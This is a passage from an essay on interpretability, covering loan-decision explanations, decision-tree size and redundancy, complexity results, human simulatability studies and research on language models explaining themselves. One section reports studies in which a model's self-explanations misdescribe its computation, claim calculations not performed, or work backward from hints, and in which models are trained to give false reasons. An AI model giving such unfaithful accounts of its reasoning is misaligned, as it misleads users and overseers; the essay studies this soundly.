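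The comparison with science is also limited when a lender owes someone a justification. Fleisher gives the example of an applicant who is told that her income was too low. He says the lender has failed to respect her right to an explanation if something else actually caused the decision. A rounded figure might be acceptable in the lender's explanation, but a false reason isn't, even if a surrogate model using that reason would have predicted every refusal correctly.

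### When a language model explains itself

People can ask a chatbot how it reached its answer, so they don't need a second model to get an explanation. The reply is usually fluent and often sounds like what a person would say. That is a reason for caution, because the chatbot learned to write from text by people.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares such a reply with evidence from inside the network. The company's researchers studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku handled simple tasks, including adding 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum roughly, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

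When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This explanation shows that the answer is correct, and a pupil could learn from it, but it misdescribes what the network did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them, because its training text contains no instructions for adding numbers inside a neural network.

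Like Claude, some other language models add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, which is very different from carrying digits.

Some of Claude's other explanations were more accurate. When it explained how it found the square root of 0.64, the researchers saw signs inside the network of the step it described, taking the square root of 64. But for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and they found no evidence of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and presented the steps as if they had led to the answer. A reader couldn't have told from the style which explanations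 were accurate.

These are a few examples from one model, so they can't show how often self-explanations are false. The evidence from inside the network is also incomplete. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be a side effect of the tools. A step the researchers didn't see may still have happened. The evidence is therefore stronger in the addition case, where they found the model using a different method from the one it described, than in the cosine case, where they only failed to find the described method.

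### Models with hidden rules

Self-explanations would be easier to judge if researchers knew in advance what the model was computing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) therefore trained known rules into the models. They made 720 versions of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained each on 100,000 examples of decisions that followed a hidden decision tree. They kept only versions that followed their rule in at least 95% of new cases.

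In one of their three scenarios, the model decides whether to buy a car. It reads ten facts about the car:

- the brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition, each with two possible values, such as new or used
- the year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price

The hidden tree uses between one and four of these facts. The researchers generated the trees at random, so a rule might make no commercial sense. Suppose the rule is to buy new cars under $52,500 and used cars at or above that price. Given a description of a new black 2020 BMW with all-wheel drive, five seats and a price of $50,000, the model outputs yes.

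The researchers trained a third of the models to add a true reason to their answer, which here would be that the car is new and costs less than $52,500. They trained another third to give a false reason that used none of the facts in the real rule. Such a model would still answer yes, but might give all-wheel drive and the number of seats as its reason. The remaining models learned only to answer yes or no.

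The test was to predict each model's answers about new cars. Two language models made the predictions. GPT-5.1 was given ten cars with the tested model's answers and wrote down its guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to the 90 other cars. In some runs GPT-5.1 was also given the tested model's stated reasons, which the researchers obtained by having that model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". In others it was given the results of a tool that examines the network's insides. One sentence in the paper suggests that GPT-5.1 was given only the stated reasons in the first kind of run, but according to the methods description it was given the ten examples as well.

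The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over all scenarios and tree sizes. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| What the predictor saw | True reasons | No reasons trained | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Examples and gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
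| Examples and relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

True reasons raised accuracy by almost nine points, and no tool did better on those models. False reasons lowered it by about two points, which is within the margin of error of roughly two points on each figure. But other evidence suggests that the false reasons misled the predictor. The predictor put the facts from those reasons into its guessed rules 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance.

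Even with true reasons, the predictor was wrong about almost one car in five. Each reason concerned only one car, and ten cars may not reach every branch of a tree with four questions and 16 possible endings. The researchers also cut off each reason after ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so some reasons were probably incomplete.

When the model gave no reasons or false ones, the most useful tools were based on gradients. A gradient measures how much the balance between yes and no would shift if part of the input changed very slightly. If the price matters to the decision, a small change to the words that state it should have a noticeable effect. Relevance patching refines this idea. Together, these tools raised the predictor's score by about 3 to 5 points over examples alone.

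The predictors were much better at identifying which facts mattered than at recovering the whole rule. On a score from 0 to 100 for naming the right facts, relevance patching scored 78.4 on the models with no trained reasons, and examples alone scored 61.6. A predictor might learn that price and condition matter without finding the $52,500 cutoff.

Circuit tracing, the approach behind Anthropic's addition example, gave no reliable improvement, and neither did several other tools that read a network's internal signals. Zhong and colleagues investigated why some of these other tools failed to help. They found that the tools' results largely reflected which fact was being examined, or had little to do with whether that fact affected the decision. For instance, a tool may detect the car's colour in the network's signals without showing whether colour affects the answer.

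Circuit tracing may still be useful. Its output was so long that the researchers had to filter and cut it to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 could read it, and a human specialist might have picked out more. But they also had another AI system try 78 ways to improve the predictor for about 25 hours, and it gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

They also prove a limit on how much any tool could help. Let $D$ be the examples, $V$ the stated reasons, $W$ the tool's results, $X$ a new car and $Y$ the model's answer. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

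$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ measures how much the tool reveals about the answer beyond what the examples, the reasons and the car's details already reveal. If the reasons already reveal the entire rule, $I$ is zero and looking inside the network can't improve the predictions. Researchers who want to show that a tool works therefore have to check whether simply asking the model would have worked just as well.

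The test was easier than most real cases in some ways, since the model was small, the facts had clear labels, and no tree had more than four questions in a row. Even so, accuracy fell quickly as the trees grew. On models with no trained reasons, predictions from relevance patching were 96.6% correct for trees with one question but only 60.8% correct for trees with four. Because language models made all the predictions, the results don't show how much a person would gain from the same explanations or how easily the false ones would fool them.

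The false reasons may have done so little damage because the predictor saw ten of them together. The reasons came from a second tree unrelated to the real decisions, so one all-wheel-drive car would get a yes "because" of its drivetrain and another a no for the same reason. Anyone who compares the two can see that something is wrong. A regulator who collected the lender's letters could look for such contradictions, but Marta can't, because she has only her own letter.

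## Is a decision tree with thousands of branches still interpretable?

If the lender published its decision tree, Marta could answer the questions herself and see what decision her answers led to, without having to trust anyone's explanation. This is easy with two questions, but a lender with millions of past loans and hundreds of facts about each borrower might train a far larger tree.

### Twenty questions and a million endings

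In a full tree of depth $d$, every path passes through $d$ questions before reaching an endpoint, called a leaf. Each level of questions doubles the number of paths, so the tree has $2^d$ leaves and $2^d - 1$ questions. At depth 20, it has 1,048,576 leaves, but each applicant answers only 20 questions.

At ten seconds a question, Marta could trace her own path in less than three and a half minutes. Reading every question in the tree at that speed would take her eight hours every day for about a year, and she would have forgotten most of them by the end.

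Lipton points out that a tree's size may grow much faster than the time it takes to run, and suggests there may be two types of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work needed for a single answer. The depth-20 tree is simulatable only in the second sense. For an ordinary neural network, the two measures barely differ, because working out one applicant's score by hand means using practically all the weights. The big tree also remains decomposable, since each question is as easy to understand as in a small tree.

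Real trees are usually lopsided. For *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) trained trees on 80 public datasets and published the results for 30. One tree, which identifies letters of the alphabet, has 2,429 leaves, and its longest path has 46 questions. A balanced tree with that many leaves would need no more than 12. Another tree has 89 leaves and a depth of 88, so it must be a single chain in which each question either leads to a classification or to the next question. A "large" tree may therefore have many leaves, long paths or both. Long paths make a decision harder for an applicant to follow, while the number of leaves matters more to an auditor who wants to review the whole tree.

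Even the number of leaves doesn't settle how hard a tree's rule is to understand. Suppose a lender looks at 20 yes-or-no facts and grants a loan to anyone who has at least 11 in their favour. Anyone can understand this rule. A tree can stop asking once it has found 11 favourable facts or 10 unfavourable ones, but it still needs

$$\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$$

leaves, whatever order the questions come in. A single ReLU unit can apply the same rule with a weight of 1 on each fact and a constant of −10, so that the lender grants the loan whenever the result is above zero. Somebody who read the unit would see the rule almost at once, and somebody who read the tree might never notice it.

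This example supports Lipton's claim that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network, but it favors the network because all the weights are equal. With 20 different weights, some negative, the unit would still be compact, but its rule would be harder to put into words.

### Facts on the path that made no difference

A path through a decision tree can be easy to follow and still mislead. One borrower in the lender's file had an income of 22,000 and a guarantor. Her path through the loan tree shows that her income is under 30,000 and that she has a guarantor. A letter based on this path would tell her that she got the loan for both reasons, but with a guarantor she would have got it at any income.

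Having a guarantor is therefore a sufficient reason for the decision, meaning a set of facts that fixes the model's output whatever the other facts are. If $v$ is the applicant and $M(v)$ is the model's answer, a set $S$ of facts is sufficient when, for every possible applicant $x$,

$$x_i = v_i \ \text{for all } i \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad M(x) = M(v).$$

Together, the facts on a path through the tree always guarantee its output. The more useful reasons are irreducible, meaning that removing any fact would lose the guarantee.

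Now suppose the lender adds questions about savings, home ownership and so on, for a total of $k$, and approves the loan if the answer to any of them is yes. An applicant who can say yes only to the last question has a path of $k$ facts. The first $k-1$ count against her, and the last alone is a sufficient reason for the approval.

A better algorithm couldn't avoid this. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that every tree which computes this rule correctly has such a path. Whichever question comes first, a yes decides the result and a no leaves the same problem with one question fewer, so the tree has to be a chain. An applicant whose only yes is to the last question must therefore go through all $k$, even though that yes alone decides the result. Nothing can be left out of the path for a refusal like Marta's, because a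 yes to any of the $k$ questions would have changed the result.

A computer can find an irreducible reason by checking which facts about an applicant rule out the opposite result. In a loan version of an example from the 2020 paper, a lender grants loans to people who earn at least 30,000 and have a permanent job, and to people whose guarantor owns a home. An applicant earns 35,000 in a temporary job and has a guarantor who owns a home. Her path through the tree has four facts, and the tree has four paths that end in refusal.

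| Path to a refusal | Facts that keep the applicant off it |
|---|---|
| Low income, no guarantor | Her income, her guarantor |
| Low income, guarantor without a home | Her income, the guarantor's home |
| High income, temporary job, no guarantor | Her guarantor |
| High income, temporary job, guarantor without a home | The guarantor's home |

Only the guarantor rules out the third path, and only the guarantor's home rules out the fourth. Those two facts also rule out the other paths, so a correct explanation can omit her income and her temporary job. Izza and colleagues automate this by removing one fact at a time and restoring it if a path to the opposite answer opens up. On a laptop, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for trees built by one of the two tree-learning programs they tested and 0.29 seconds for trees built by the other.

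Redundant paths, those with at least one unnecessary fact, were common. One of the programs, Interpretable AI, is meant to produce readable trees, and the researchers limited it to a depth of six. On average, 32.1% of the paths in its trees were redundant, compared with 46.9% for the other program, ITI. For a lending dataset, Interpretable AI produced a tree with 23 paths, 73% of which were redundant, and about a quarter of the facts on those paths were unnecessary. The redundant paths covered 80% of all possible combinations of facts, though not necessarily 80% of real borrowers.

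The 2022 paper extends the search to published trees. It lists 24 examples from textbooks and research papers, and every one has at least one redundant path. In trees from algorithms that look for the best possible small tree, 55% to 75% of the paths are redundant. One of these paths checks five facts when two would settle the answer. Izza and colleagues worry that unnecessary facts could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis. They examined a tree with 20 paths from a medical application and found that 65% of the paths were redundant.

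Their figures for very deep trees are more dramatic but less reliable. In a tree for a thyroid dataset, one path has 40 questions, while five or six facts are enough to determine the answer. Comparing questions with facts can exaggerate the redundancy, because a deep path may include several questions about the same fact, such as whether someone's income is over 30,000 and later whether it is over 40,000. In another tree, one path has 16 questions even though the dataset has only 12 facts about each person, so some questions must be about the same fact.

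Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. If it means instead that someone can follow how the model works, a redundant path doesn't count against the tree, because the path correctly describes what happened. The loan tree did check the borrower's income before it checked her guarantor. An engineer looking for a mistake needs to know every check on the path. The borrower probably wants to know which facts decided the outcome, so the path is a poor explanation for her.

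The two kinds of account can have no facts in common. Suppose an applicant earns 41,000 and has a guarantor. The tree grants the loan after the income question, so the guarantor isn't on her path, but having one would have been enough. Telling her that she got the loan because of her guarantor would describe the rule correctly but misdescribe the computation. Izza and colleagues therefore separate reasons that use only the facts on the path from reasons that may use any fact about the applicant, and their 2022 paper concentrates on the first kind.

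A decision may also have many irreducible reasons. The 2022 paper reports a path of ten questions that has 39 irreducible reasons, each containing two to four facts. Under the rule that requires 11 favourable facts out of 20, an applicant with 15 has 1,365 sufficient reasons of 11 facts each. Every one is correct, but a letter that gave only one would leave out the simple rule behind the decision. A lender with several true reasons to choose from could also pick the one least likely to cause a complaint.

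Still, Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations doesn't apply to these reasons, because a computer can check each one against all the other paths.

### What a computer can find out about a large tree

A computer can visit a million leaves in seconds, which makes some questions about a large tree easy to answer exactly, even though nobody could read that many leaves with much understanding. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare how hard several such questions are to answer for different types of model. They call one type more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question belongs to an easier class of problems for the first type than for the second.

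They introduce the questions with an imaginary journal that uses a model to reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get her paper accepted. She might ask which facts, such as having more than ten pages and a small font, were enough to get it rejected regardless of everything else. Or she might ask what share of papers with a certain feature the journal accepts.

The easiest problems in their comparison take polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check but may be hard to find. #P-complete problems involve counting all the solutions, and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are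 probably hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly.

| Question about one applicant | Decision tree | Single weighted sum | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most $k$ facts alter the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ facts? | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
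| With some facts fixed, how many combinations of the others get a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

These results apply to models whose inputs and outputs are all yes-or-no, and to trees that check each input at most once on a path.

To find the smallest change, a computer starts at the leaves and works up. It gives each point $u$ in the tree a cost $c(u)$, the number of facts the applicant would have to change to get the other answer from there:

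$$c(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } u \text{ is a leaf with the other answer} \\ \infty & \text{if } u \text{ is a leaf with the same answer} \\ \min\{c(\text{her branch}),\ 1 + c(\text{other branch})\} & \text{if } u \text{ is a question} \end{cases}$$

At the guarantor question, Marta needs one change, because her current answer leads only to a refusal and the other answer leads to a loan. At the income question, both branches also require one change, so she can get the loan by changing her answer to either question. A full tree of depth 20 would need about two million of these calculations, which a computer can do easily.

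The network with 200 facts per applicant is much harder to search. If those facts were all yes-or-no, the engineer could try every pair of changes in 19,900 tests, but trying every set of ten would take more than $10^{16}$. A cleverer method might still work well on a particular network, because the NP-completeness result means only that no known method is fast on every network.

Checking a sufficient reason in a tree is just as simple. The computer discards every path that conflicts with the stated facts and checks that the remaining paths all give the same answer. The lender could therefore guarantee that it refuses everyone with a low income and no guarantor, even if its tree had a million leaves. The coNP-completeness result suggests that more patience might not have helped the engineer rule out exceptions in the network.

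Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a tree. This doesn't contradict the results of Izza and colleagues, because an irreducible reason may not be the shortest one. In one of their examples, a set of two facts is enough to fix the answer, and so is a set of three that shares one fact with the first. A lender could therefore remove every unnecessary fact from a letter without knowing whether a different set of facts would make a shorter one.

 

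In that example, neither reason would still guarantee the answer if you removed a fact from it, yet one is longer than the other. For a single weighted sum, a computer can easily find the shortest reason. It ranks the applicant's facts by how much each one supports the answer, then adds them to the reason in that order until the remaining facts can't reverse the answer.

Counting the combinations of facts that lead to a loan is easier for a tree than for a weighted sum or a network. With $n$ yes-or-no facts, a leaf that grants the loan after $d$ questions covers $2^{n-d}$ combinations, and a computer adds up the totals for all such leaves. In the loan tree, the leaf after the income question covers two combinations and the one after the guarantor question covers one, so three kinds of applicant get a loan. For a weighted sum, an exact count is a hard problem, though Barceló and colleagues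 show that a computer can quickly get a good approximation. For a network, under standard assumptions, a computer can't quickly get even a good approximation. So trees and weighted sums each do better on one question, and networks never do better than either.

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. It concerns the worst case, and they suggest that a finer analysis could show what makes a model hard to interpret in practice. Another problem with using it to defend large trees is that "fast" means fast for the size of the tree, and a tree may be enormously bigger than another model that computes the same rule. The rule about 11 favourable facts needs 352,716 leaves as a tree and 21 numbers as a single unit. Turning a network into an equivalent tree may therefore make questions about it easier only relative to the tree's much larger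 size.

Researchers have since applied this kind of analysis to ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, often trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when a computer can efficiently produce explanations of ensembles.

### How well people follow the steps

None of these results involve people, but in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could run three types of model by hand. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high school education, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full attempt.

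Each participant got a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. A logistic regression is a weighted sum that a formula turns into a probability. The tree was a diagram, and the other two models were worksheets with blanks for each multiplication and total. Participants first worked out each model's answer for a given input. They then said what the answer would be after a small change to the input, without blanks for redoing the calculation. The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time.

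| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better with the trees on both tasks. On the original input, the gap between logistic regression and the network was too small to rule out chance, possibly because the two worksheets looked similar. On the changed input, people answered questions about the network no better than the researchers would expect from guessing.

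If the participants who couldn't follow the tree guessed, and half of their guesses were right, the 77% score for trees would mean that only about 54% had followed it. These participants said they had tried, and they were working with small trees and could see the whole diagram. It would be optimistic to assume that nearly every loan applicant could trace her own path.

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performs on an input. In their example tree, an input takes 17 operations if it reaches its answer at depth 5 and 32 at depth 10, since each question adds three. As the count rose, people's accuracy fell for trees but showed no clear trend for logistic regression or the networks. People also took longer when there were more operations, and some needed over half an hour for a network.

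For a tree, this count measures the length of one path and leaves out all the branches that the input doesn't reach. The experiment therefore shows that long paths are harder to follow, but not how well people follow a short path in a huge tree or whether anyone understood a tree as a whole. Small slips could explain the falling accuracy. Someone who answers 99% of the questions correctly has a 95% chance of answering five without a mistake, but only an 82% chance of answering 20 without one.

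Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. Only the neural networks in their study needed that many, so the type of model may have caused the difficulty. By their count, following a path of 20 questions through a decision tree would take 62 operations, which is below 100 but doesn't show whether most people could do it.

Earlier studies, as Slack and colleagues describe them, don't show that a larger model is always worse for people. In six experiments with 150 people each, Lage and colleagues (2018) varied the complexity of decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. Participants took longer with more complex sets, but complexity had no significant link with their accuracy. In Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), people rated decision trees as more understandable than rule-based models. These ratings measured impressions, and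 people can be wrong about how well they understand something.

People may not even prefer the shortest explanation. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, which gave the example of temperatures on odd and even days, argues that longer explanations can be more convincing when other things are equal. A lender that gave Marta's income as its only reason might seem careless, while one that also mentioned her debts and savings would seem to have looked at her application properly. But the extra facts could be the unnecessary ones on her path, making the letter more convincing but no more informative, so an explanation's appeal and its usefulness need to be tested separately.

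### Does the tree have to be so large?

A lender might accept a tree that nobody can read as a whole because it expects the tree to be more accurate. Izza and colleagues' results on 30 datasets give some reason to check this first. ITI produced trees with more than 200 leaves on seven of the datasets. On five of those seven, the tree from Interpretable AI was more accurate, even though its depth limit restricted it to 64 leaves. On the lending data, the Interpretable AI tree had 23 leaves and was 73% accurate, while the ITI tree had 254 leaves and was 65% accurate.

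The two programs learn in different ways, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to size. A larger tree can also be worth having. On the letter-recognition data, a tree with 2,429 leaves classified 68% of cases correctly, compared with 58% for one with 64 leaves. That improvement took 38 times as many leaves, and the larger tree still misclassified almost a third of the cases.

Trees also tend to stay small when someone has already measured the facts that matter. Both programs sorted the mushrooms in one dataset with 100% accuracy, using trees of 12 and 20 leaves. The letter dataset, however, describes each printed letter by 16 numbers, such as its width and the average position of its dark pixels. A person can understand a question about any of these numbers, but no short series of such questions captures what makes something a "G" rather than a "C".

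The facts a tree tests should also mean something to the reader. Lipton's example of a readable question is whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, the inputs had names like "a" and "b", and many participants still followed the tree to the right answer without knowing what the decision was about. A loan applicant who did the same with coded questions could confirm that the lender had applied its tree correctly, but she wouldn't learn why she was refused.

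### Finding a mistake nobody was looking for

Defenders of large trees can fairly say that many applicants could trace the decisions made about them, and that an engineer could get exact answers about everyone else's. For example, a computer could check whether any path in the tree refuses someone with an income over 100,000, and show her every path that does. She couldn't be nearly as sure of the answer with a large neural network.

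In the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk, people who could read what the model had learned could see the mistake. In a tree with a million leaves, asthma might appear on thousands of paths, raising the risk on some and lowering it on others, depending on age and other illnesses. A doctor who suspected a problem could have a computer search for it, but without that suspicion she would probably never find it, even though every question in the tree was in plain English.

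## What does it mean to be able to understand a computation in principle?

The doctor who would probably miss the asthma mistake could, in principle, have read all million leaves of the tree. People also use the phrase "in principle" to defend neural networks. The blog post *neural networks are rather transparent* (2017) disputes the claim that what a network does is "impossible to find out even in principle". It attributes most of the difficulty of understanding a network to the complexity of the information it encodes, as with the tax code, and the rest to designers who often have goals other than making it understandable.

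The post is right that nobody has hidden anything in a network whose weights are stored in a file. But "in principle" can mean several things, and some of them require much more of a person than others.

| What "in principle" may mean | Loan tree | Network with 50,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with the file can inspect every step | Yes | Yes |
| A person with unlimited paper and time could run it | Yes | Yes |
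| A person could run it from memory after some hours of study | Yes | No |
| A person who knows how it works could say roughly what it will do without running it | Yes | The engineer can't |

The claims about inspecting every step and running the model by hand are true of every program. A program is a finite list of instructions, each simple enough that a patient person with a pencil could carry it out without judgment. When Alan Turing defined computation in 1936, he modelled it on a person working on paper. Both claims are therefore as true of a chatbot as of the loan tree, though neither is true of a loan officer's brain, which nobody can step through.

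The requirements about memory and prediction are harder to meet, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A person may be able to run a procedure exactly without an intuitive sense of its results, or may have that sense but get the details wrong. The words "who knows how it works" are also necessary, because any chess player can predict that a strong program will beat her without knowing how it works.

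### Running it from memory

Matthew Barnett proposed a version of the memory claim in a 2019 post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. He was unhappy with Lipton's definition of simulatability, which requires that a person be able to step through a model in reasonable time. If a person could do that with a program that plays a game better than any human, she could beat every human too, so the definition seems to rule out superhuman models.

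His example was Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses a move in a game by playing out many continuations and favouring the moves that turn out well. Nobody could do this by hand fast enough to finish a game, yet the method is easy to explain. *limits to legibility* makes a similar distinction within AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It calls the tree search naturally legible, because the "argument" for a move is just a sequence of board positions, and contrasts this with the neural network.

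A commenter replied that simple models can be superhuman. Training might discover a very simple method of prediction that people had overlooked, and anyone could then step through it. That seems right, though the commenter added that deep learning doesn't work this way.

Barnett separates "decision simulatability", which means stepping through an algorithm to the same output, from "theory simulatability". The test for theory simulatability is whether a person who has studied the algorithm for a few hours can then carry it out without access to it, using only a pen and a blank sheet of paper. She may take a very long time, but she must know what to do. After an hour studying Monte Carlo tree search, she could play games with it, but an hour studying the weights of an image network wouldn't let her classify a single picture unless the network was small enough to memorize.

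That exception weakens the test more than it seems to, because a person could pass without understanding what the network does. The three-unit loan network has twelve numbers. Someone could memorize them in a few minutes and run the network correctly on paper without ever noticing that units A and B work together as a switch.

Some models that people usually call readable also fail the test. A commenter pointed out that nobody could operate a large decision tree this way, because they wouldn't remember all the questions and how they fit together. People could build a new tree from data, but they could do the same with a network. The commenter thought that large trees and neural networks were both uninterpretable, and objected only to a definition that was supposed to favour trees. Barnett agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones, and noted that tree regularization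 penalizes them for that reason. The commenter replied that an accurate tree for a complex task such as image classification will be large even with the penalty. The letter-recognition tree with 2,429 leaves supports this reply, since it still misclassified almost a third of its letters.

Another objection in the thread was that a network can be described briefly, because a person who knew the training algorithm, the training data and the method for choosing the starting weights could retrain it on paper. Computers produce their "random" starting weights by a fixed procedure, so she could repeat that too. Barnett replied that she would have to memorize all the data, and that in any case this shows only that the training procedure is transparent. People want to understand the model that training produces.

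That is a fair reply, but it makes the verdict depend on whether "the algorithm" is the finished model or the procedure that produces it. Barnett said he hadn't meant people to take the definition too seriously, and suggested "practically simulatable" as a better name. The definition is a useful rule of thumb because it shows that the amount a person has to remember matters more than whether the model is a tree or a network.

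### Short programs that take a long time

One commenter thought the real distinction was compressibility. The standard measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces given data. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the list of results.

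The trouble is that a short program may exist without anyone being able to find it. The output of a random-number generator looks like coin tosses to someone who doesn't know the starting value, although a few lines of code produce all of it. The exchange under Barnett's post therefore moved on to what a person could compress in the time available, and ended with a measure called Kt complexity:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left[\mathrm{len}(p) + \log_2 t(p)\right].$$

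Here $x$ is the data, $p$ is any program that produces it, $\mathrm{len}(p)$ is the program's length in bits and $t(p)$ is the number of steps it takes. We can read the formula as the logarithm of the number of steps a blind search for the program would take. There are about $2^L$ programs of length $L$, so trying them all for $t$ steps each takes about $2^L \times t$ steps, and the logarithm of that is $L + \log_2 t$. Data with a low Kt complexity have a short description that a blind search would find relatively soon.

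Kt complexity improves on program length alone, but it doesn't match what is hard for people. Suppose two programs produce the same answers. One is 1,000 bits long and takes $2^{40}$ steps, for a total of 1,040. The other is 2,000 bits long and takes $2^{20}$ steps, for a total of 2,020. The shorter program scores as much simpler, but at one step a second, a person would need about 35,000 years to run it, compared with twelve days for the longer one. The formula counts a doubling of the work as equal to one more bit of program, but for a person, repeated doubling soon becomes much harder than remembering the extra bits.

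Researchers can at least estimate how compressible a trained network is. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues do this with lossy compression, which shrinks something by discarding detail. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and later suddenly starts answering new ones perfectly. A network's complexity rose while it was memorizing. It fell again as the network began to generalize, but only if the network was trained with regularization, which discourages complicated solutions. Otherwise complexity stayed high and the network never generalized.

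DeMoss and colleagues present this as a way to ask when a network "understands" its task. A fall in complexity is encouraging for a person who wants to understand the network, because it means a simpler description has become possible, but she still has to find that description and make sense of it.

### Opaque to whom, and when

No version of "a person could" specifies which person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), explicitly defined opacity relative to a particular person. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she doesn't then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge about it. The loan tree is opaque to Marta when she opens her refusal letter, but it stops being opaque to her if the lender sends her the tree and she reads it.

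Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially epistemically opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements. This rules out the imaginary person with unlimited time, because no human being would live long enough to work through a network with 100 billion weights.

However, much depends on what counts as "relevant". Nobody could check a sum of a billion numbers by hand, since at one addition a second it would take over 30 years without sleep. If every addition is relevant, the sum is essentially opaque to all of us. Yet anyone who can add understands what the computer did, and can ignore the individual additions because each does the same job. A network is harder to understand because nobody can say in advance which of its steps can be ignored in this way.

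The "someone" in the definition might also be a group. Under Daniel Filan's post *an analytic perspective on ai alignment*, a commenter with long training in computer science admits to not understanding the mechanism of a laptop, though human civilization as a whole does. Another comment expresses doubt that anyone understands how a laptop loads a website, down to the individual logic gates. So a machine may be too complex for any one person to understand while the companies that build it understand it fully. Filan wants neural networks to be understandable to their developers, not to the general public, and he describes even that as difficult.

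Filan also raises the possibility that some of the information needed to analyse a network is impossible to extract in polynomial time. The information would be in the weights and open to inspection, but the work of extracting it could grow so fast with the size of the network that neither a person nor a computer would ever finish. Assuming unlimited time hides this problem. Filan says only that this is imaginable, but Barceló and colleagues give a reason to take it seriously. They found that even checking whether a few facts guarantee a ReLU network's answer is coNP-complete.

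### Knowing what will happen without calculating it

Understanding a computation requires more than the patience to follow every step. Otherwise, a fast enough computer would understand everything it ran. The philosopher Henk de Regt, in work that began with Dennis Dieks, gives a criterion that patience alone can't meet: a scientific theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations.

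One of their examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. When a gas is heated in a closed container, its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A physicist can see at once that the pressure will rise, and calculate later by how much.

De Regt's criterion is about theories, but it applies easily to a trained model if we treat a person's account of how the model works as the theory. Someone who knows that units A and B of the three-unit loan network act as a switch at 30,000, and that unit C can only add to the score, can say straight away that people who earn 50,000 get the loan with or without a guarantor, while a person who knows only the weights has to run both cases and compare them.

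De Regt asks for characteristic consequences, not for each output, so a person can meet his standard even when a computation has no shortcut. Cryptographers, for example, design hash functions, which turn any message into a short scrambled code, so that nobody can predict the code without running the function. It would be odd to say that the designer of a hash function doesn't understand it, and she does meet the standard, because she knows that changing one letter of the message will change about half the bits of the code. A programmer also meets it if he can't say which move Monte Carlo tree search will choose, but knows that it will usually choose better if it has longer to search.

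This makes prediction the most useful of the four claims, though the least exact. The ability to predict a model's behavior comes in degrees and depends on the question. An engineer might be able to predict how a model treats income but not how it treats missing data.

### Perfect chess from a table

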